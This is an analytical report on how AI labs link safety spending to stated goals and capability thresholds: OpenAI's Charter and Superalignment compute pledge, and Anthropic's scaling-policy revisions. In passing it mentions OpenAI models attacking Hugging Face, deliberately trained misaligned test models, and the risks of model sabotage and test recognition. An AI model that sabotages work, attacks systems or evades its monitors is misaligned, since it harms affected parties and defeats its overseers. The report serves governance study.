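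The clause is part of a statement of goals, but its trigger is a rival's progress in capabilities. To apply it, OpenAI would have to judge how close another lab was to building AGI, whether that lab was careful enough, and whether its values were right. As a competitor, OpenAI could easily find reasons to decide that the other lab fell short on each. If the clause worked, the benefit would be enormous, because OpenAI would stop competing instead of adjusting its research budget by a few percentage points.

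It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by this promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to assist a rival is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The passage doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

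Altman does not mention the Charter, so he neither keeps the clause nor withdraws it. Euronews (2026) treated the two documents as an old version and a new one. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work. But OpenAI still publishes the Charter, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company whether the promise stands and what it has done to prepare to keep it.

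OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also included a commitment based on AGI. For years, it provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traced how OpenAI had described this clause since 2019 and concluded that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles. The timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI kept AGI in its mission, but achieving it would apparently no longer end Microsoft's commercial rights.

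### Goals with legal force

The Charter matters more than an ordinary web page because Delaware and California wrote it into the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The two states' attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and the nonprofit must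 give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in that mission.

The two states describe the Charter slightly differently. According to Delaware's announcement, the company will use its principles to carry out the mission. Under California's agreement, the company will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use." Under either wording, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the promise to assist a rival lapsed when Altman published a different list, though no court has decided the question.

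These terms partly answer Ebrahim's worry that nobody could hold the boards to safety, and they have had some effect. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. The agreement also required a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, records that the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026 met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

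None of this sets an amount of safety investment. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time board members.

When the restructuring was announced, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that "safety will be prioritized", as Ebrahim recalls in an article published by The Fletcher School. Bonta's office has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety and of misleading the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

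The suit shows how a lab's public statements can be used against it, which is what those who favor tying safety investment to stated goals want. It also gives labs a reason to make fewer statements. Not For Private Gain argues that this has already happened with OpenAI's safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a narrower set of rules to comply with California's SB 53, which allows penalties if the company breaks them, and kept its stricter voluntary rules in a separate document.

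### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In Anthropic's case, people dispute whether a goal existed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 and said the largest version outperformed competitors on most common tests.

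Some people who followed Anthropic closely objected that its leaders had told them it would not push the frontier forward. Others replied that the company had never publicly committed to this. In the same 2023 essay, Anthropic had argued that it needed frontier models to do useful safety research.

Anthropic's strategy clearly changed, since it had once held back a model and was now competing for the lead. That change alone makes the early stance useless as a basis for setting safety investment, however sincerely anyone held it. Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on private conversations that outsiders cannot check, though its later decision to drop a written commitment to pause is a clearer case. Its safety share was estimated at 6 percent for a week in July 2026, but no comparable estimate exists for 2022 or 2023, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the share rose or fell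 as the strategy changed.

Meta changed both its stated position on open models and its strategy. Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, argued that Meta should release its models' weights, the trained numbers that allow anyone to run a model. He wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company has since moved to closed models. His support for releasing weights was already conditional in 2024, when he said Meta would stop if a model became too dangerous to share.

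It is hard to know whether this change helps or harms safety. A company can monitor a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. But outside researchers can't study a closed model in detail. Zuckerberg gave no figure for safety investment in either statement.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and Google's James Manyika explained in a post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead.

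This change of wording permitted a change of strategy. In July 2025 Google was one of four AI companies to win US Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each, although such a contract does not prove that Google is working on weapons. There is no sign that Google made a matching cut in safety work. On the day it removed the list, Google DeepMind published an expanded version of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A safety budget based on Google's stated principles would therefore have fallen on the same day that Google DeepMind added safety requirements.

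### Goals that have lasted

Some stated goals have stayed the same. The best documented is OpenAI's goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which was in its 2018 Charter and which Altman repeated almost word for word in April 2026. Anthropic's founding purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, also seems fairly stable. Willison looked for Anthropic documents comparable to OpenAI's filings and called them "much less interesting". Because he was looking for edits, this suggests that he found few worth reporting.

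Both of these goals are extremely broad. OpenAI kept its goal while it went from a nonprofit research lab to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could probably have kept it through several other changes of direction. It dropped its more specific goals, such as sharing its plans openly and doing without a financial return. This makes it hard to base a safety budget on stated goals, because a formula needs something specific, and "benefits all of humanity" is compatible with a safety share of 2 percent or 60 percent.

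The target for March 2028 is a partial exception. It is fairly specific, and OpenAI repeated it unchanged in September 2026 after meeting its earlier target. But the 2028 target was less than a year old at that point.

### When a lab should change its mind

Altman argues that it would be odd for a company never to revise its goals in a field moving this fast. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers the worry misplaced. The episode led OpenAI to release models in steps and learn from how people use them. If the company had treated its first view of GPT-2 as a permanent commitment, it would have missed that lesson and put some of its safety effort into guarding a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

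However, a lab decides for itself which facts justify changing its stated goals. Google gave competition as one of its reasons, and the same reason could justify dropping almost any restriction that costs money. Promises like OpenAI's to assist a rival are meant for times when competition is fierce, so a lab that reconsiders them then has kept them only while they required no sacrifice.

Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which is a reasonable standard for telling good revisions from bad ones. OpenAI met that standard in 2018, when it warned in its Charter that it would publish less and explained why. It fell short in the post that contains the promise, because Altman left out the commitment to assist a rival without saying whether OpenAI had given it up, or why.

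A funder or regulator who still wanted to use goals could delay the effect of revisions that lower a lab's safety requirement. For example, if Lab B rewrote its mission statement under the invented goal rule, the old requirement could stay in force for another twelve months. The lab could still correct a goal that no longer made sense, but it would have to finish the safety projects it had started under the old goal. A lab that raised its ambitions would have to increase its safety work immediately.

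## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge is the clearest test so far of a safety budget based on a stated goal, because the company announced the goal, the amount and a deadline together. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a July 5 post by senior OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that OpenAI had no way to control it. The company was therefore starting a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for four years of work on the problem.

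The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI could then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align much more capable systems. The team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge them. It also needed automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside a model. It planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would catch them. Training extra models takes a lot of chips, so a pledge of compute made more sense for this team than for researchers who mostly read transcripts.

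OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. Its goal included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved them. OpenAI didn't explain why the work needed 20 percent of its compute rather than 10 or 40. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

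### "Secured to date"

In July 2023, OpenAI promised only a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", a severe limit that Leike's shorthand left out. The South China Morning Post also dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", so the promise sounded like a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing capacity for four years or a fifth of one year's supply spread over four years. The first is four times as much as the second. According to a source whom Kahn (2024) quotes in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned which one the company meant. The source thought OpenAI could even keep the promise by providing 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

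Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its compute tripled each year after that. The percentages below are shares of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.

| Year | All compute | If the promise is 20 units every year | If the promise is 20 units in total, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 units | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 units | 6.7% | 1.7% |
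| Third | 900 units | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 units | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The company has 4,000 units of compute over the four years. The pledge's wording requires 80 or 20 of those units to go to alignment, while someone who took it to mean a fifth of the total would expect 800.

The growth rate is an assumption based on data on spending and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 2 percent of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. Since newer chips do more computing per watt, the true share probably fell faster than the table shows.

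"Secured" is also vague. Friar notes that securing compute takes commitments years in advance. If OpenAI meant to include chips it had ordered but not yet received, the promised amount would be larger.

A fixed amount also gives a growing company a reason to wait. The company in the table uses about 7.4 units a day in its fourth year, so it could deliver all 20 units in less than three days, or all 80 in about 11. Waiting would let it keep scarce chips for other uses in the early years, but the alignment researchers would get most of their compute just as their deadline arrived.

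### The end of the Superalignment team

Superalignment lasted just over ten months. It completed some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike followed within hours, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. Explaining his departure on May 17, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company.

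Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. Senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

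Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

These people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources largely agreed with one another and with Leike, who had criticized the company under his own name. The team almost certainly got much less compute than it expected.

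It is less clear whether OpenAI had already broken its promise. A team that received 5 percent of the 2023 compute in its first year would have been on schedule to receive the full 20 percent over four years. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team received. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute for the fourth year, almost any allocation in 2024, however small, would have been consistent with the promise.

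Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, since labs have to ration chips and a team of about 25 might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute well. But that doesn't explain why managers kept rejecting requests from a team that was getting far less than its expected share.

### How OpenAI answered

Altman and Brockman wrote in response to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep increasing its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They were now tying safety work to the models OpenAI was building instead of to superintelligence, but they didn't commit to an amount.

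In a 2024 letter that Senator Schatz's office published, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the 20 percent commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, replied that the company was upholding the commitment and had always intended it for safety work across the company, not for a single team. He did not give the actual percentage, which the senators had requested only if OpenAI was not going to honor the commitment.

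In a post on August 1, 2024, which NDTV reproduced, Altman similarly described the promise as giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI was partly right, because the 2023 post dedicated the compute to a problem and said that many teams would contribute to solving it. But that problem was aligning superintelligence, and the post said Superalignment's work would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under Altman's later wording, compute for a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count toward the 20 percent, even if the filter did nothing to help align superintelligence.

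Altman also left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger even though his version was easier to fulfill. OpenAI has not published a figure that would let outsiders check either version. Anthropic has at least given its 6 percent estimate for one week.

### Later safety teams

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organization so that they would not be "cloistered". Holmes also thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority. There is a reasonable case for the move, because safety researchers who work beside the people training the next model can notice problems earlier. But it makes a compute pledge harder to check, because there is no longer a separate team whose allocation anyone could compare with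 the promise.

In September 2024 Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. Gizmodo describes it as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but its work was quite different. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it had seven employees and was meant to promote OpenAI's mission. The article broke the news in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its staff. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned that July. A small team with that job probably used little compute, so its closure is weak evidence about the pledge.

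OpenAI's Preparedness team is more relevant to safety spending because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another job the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shut the team down at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Neither side disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks within existing teams, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

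The same summer, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) counts this as the second such move in less than two years. Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led AI safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

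This turnover makes it harder to keep a four-year promise, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI cut its safety spending. In August 2026 the company was adding to it. A new monitoring system for its riskiest work increased the compute used for that work by about 20 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra compute. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

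The new 20 percent figure matches the pledge only by coincidence, because it applies only to the work OpenAI monitors. If that work used 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring would add 6. That would still be a much larger share than the 0.7 percent the pledge might provide by its fourth year. OpenAI added this monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face and Astra did well on hacking tests. However, monitoring today's agents is different from working out how to align superintelligence.

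In September 2026 OpenAI was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher, now by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment's deadline. The system planned in 2023 was meant to work on alignment, while the new one is supposed to advance AI research generally. OpenAI says the new system could also serve as an automated alignment researcher, but it has not attached a share of compute for alignment to the goal.

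### What a capability rule would have fixed

A capability rule could have prevented the pledge from shrinking relative to the company. Under the hypothetical rule for Lab A and Lab B, the safety share rises by 3 percentage points each time the time horizon doubles, whereas OpenAI's promised share in the table falls by two-thirds every year.

Much of that improvement comes from calculating the share from current compute, which a goal-based pledge could also do. If OpenAI had promised superintelligence alignment 20 percent of each year's compute, the amount would have grown from 20 units to 540 over the four years. Under proposals for larger fixed shares, the amount would also grow with total compute. A capability rule differs because it gives the lab a reason to raise the percentage as its models improve.

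A rule based on measured capabilities would not have solved the lack of published accounts. In 2023 outsiders could test OpenAI's public models, but they couldn't see how many chips Superalignment was using. A capability score would have shown how much safety work the rule required, but outsiders would still have needed the company's records to find out how much OpenAI did. If OpenAI had published its safety compute every quarter, people could have seen a shortfall by the end of 2023. Instead, they had to wait until researchers resigned and anonymous sources talked to a reporter.

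A capability rule would only partly solve the lack of an outside check. Independent testers can check how capable a model is, but they cannot check from outside how a lab divides its compute. By November 2026 OpenAI had let METR and three other groups begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their job as evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They could do all of that well without finding out whether the company had kept its compute pledge.

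A capability rule also would not have removed the dependence on one team and its most influential member. It might have made refusals slightly harder, because managers would have had to dispute a test result as well as argue with Leike. But if the same managers still controlled the quarterly budget, they could have refused the team's requests anyway. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed to give someone outside the research management the power to enforce the allocation.

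A capability rule could also have made the program smaller at the start, as it did for Lab B, because the models of July 2023 were weak by today's standards. OpenAI's stated goal gave it a reason to start early, even though the team did not get the compute it needed from the pledge.

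## Safeguards that are triggered by capability thresholds

Frontier labs already tie some of their safety work to capabilities through if-then commitments, which are promises to put a given safeguard in place once a model reaches a given capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, worked with METR to develop the idea in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that they wanted a "forcing function". They expected a company to try hard to get protections ready if it had publicly said that training a certain model without them was unsafe, because falling short would be embarrassing.

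A lab commits to threshold-based safeguards in four steps. It names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It chooses a test and decides which result counts as crossing the threshold. Then it lists the safeguards required for a model that crosses it. Finally, it decides what to do if the model is ready before the safeguards are. In the early policies, this meant holding back the model.

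Anthropic published the first full set of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, on the second level. A model on this level might give some information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach the third level if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, compared with having only search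 engines and textbooks.

No lab can directly test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, because it would have to watch someone try. Anthropic started with tests of biological knowledge, and its models eventually passed most of the quick ones. By February 2026, the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high either (Anthropic, 2026). The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

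The tests also have to give enough warning. Anthropic originally planned to repeat them whenever a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A model just below that point could then grow fourfold before the next test and still have less than two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

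How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If the pace doubles, it lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to support a precise figure.

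That month, Anthropic (2026) also described the safeguards it planned for the third level. It would control who could use the model with fewer restrictions, and classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. Other models would check conversations afterward, with a model that was cheap to run passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. A rapid-response process would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions. Anthropic planned tighter security to stop criminals from stealing the model and running it without these protections.

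Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold, because it treats uncertain cases as if the model had. The company credits its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and this is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. The claim is Anthropic's own, but the safeguards exist, and the company committed to them well before it needed them.

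A lab also has to keep its safeguards working after switching them on. A cybersecurity blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic has since disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

### The promise to pause

The safeguards against biological weapons were ready in time. In 2023, Anthropic promised that if safeguards were not ready, it would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it described this promise to the British government as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

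The promise was demanding. When Anthropic launched the policy, it warned that the fourth safety level might require solving open research problems, such as how to look inside a model to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. If researchers hadn't solved those problems by the time models that needed that level arrived, Anthropic would have had to stop and wait until they did.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
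|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from each threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; stopped promising to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
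| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Removed the promise to pause; separated Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April 2 to May 26, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; rewrote the one for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; changed some rules on risk reports |

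When Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on December 2, version 3.4 was still the latest.

Even before version 3.0, Anthropic had loosened some requirements. In its first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third-level safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from the large number of people who could use an unprotected model, not from the few employees capable of stealing one. That argument is sensible, but the company still relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

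Anthropic kept the central promise throughout these changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one lab stops to build safeguards while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the lab that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

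Anthropic had other reasons too. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade rivals and governments that a danger had arrived, and the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed impossible for a single company to achieve. The research institute RAND describes its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

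Another reason, which Williams and Freund mention, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Lab A had a similar incentive to make its models score badly under the invented capability rule.

Anthropic now lists what it plans to do by itself separately from what it thinks every frontier lab should do.

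| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present safeguards or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses of its models and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
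| Sabotaging important work without being caught | Report on its models' abilities and behavior and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

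Anthropic's own plan mostly lists activities, while its recommendations describe results. A lab could carry out every activity listed for automated AI research and still be unable to argue convincingly that its models were safe. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its recommendations for ordinary chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do the same. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it would wait until its own protections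 were at least as good as theirs. It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a reasonable cost, but not necessarily to delay a model in the meantime.

Neither promise covers the situation that Anthropic used to justify the change, in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, though it may still choose one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary.

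### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic introduced two new kinds of document with version 3.0. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which the company grades its own progress. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it.

Anthropic has reached several of its safety goals so far. By April 2026 it had launched a set of unconventional security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this in October, almost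 three months early. Launching a project is a much weaker achievement than matching several hundred outside testers, so readers have to check what each goal required.

The second new document is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and must include an overall judgment of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, argues from eight numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. It then lists weaknesses in that argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other labs' models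 already pose.

These reports give outsiders specific claims to dispute. In a section of the February 2026 edition, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. However, Anthropic didn't need METR's approval to carry on.

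### The charge of a broken promise

Many people who had relied on the policy were angry about version 3.0. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning many of its earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Another says the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions.

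Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and in his writing on if-then commitments he had allowed for "escape clauses" in case reckless competitors got ahead.

The wording of the 2023 policy supports the critics. Anthropic wrote that it committed to pause, and it allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". It also said it would not lower its standard because other companies had released dangerous models, since doing so could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote to version 2.0, which covered rivals that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky may have been consistent, but someone who read the first version would have had little reason to expect that ordinary competition could release Anthropic from its promise.

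It is harder to show that Anthropic ever violated the promise while it was in force. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had done so. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

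Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They emphasize that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future protections, not its existing ones. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless. The new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

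This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's candor, but it isn't encouraging for anyone who wants to base safety investment on such promises. If well-informed observers never expected the company to pause, the commitment was worth much less than it appeared.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, had two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 are the kind of response such a rule is meant to produce.

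Under that edition, OpenAI could also lower its own requirements if another lab released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to confirm what the rival had done, announce its own change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI issued a newer framework in November 2026, so the 2025 conditions may no longer apply in that form.

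Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company tests for early warning signs that a model is approaching one. The February 2025 edition described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other labs did something similar. This wording was vaguer than OpenAI's clause and came a year before Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to others.

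If several labs reserve the right to relax their safeguards, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose three labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If one of the three only has to stay above the worst competitor, it could drop to 4, and the other two could then cite both labs as a reason to relax their own safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk was meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would have judged whether it had met the condition.

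### A threshold that keeps moving

Labs can revise the thresholds as well as the promises attached to them. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version covers models that can stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop such weapons, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires less damage but probably more ability, since a model can give significant help long before it can replace a world-leading expert. It is hard to tell whether the threshold has become easier or harder to reach.

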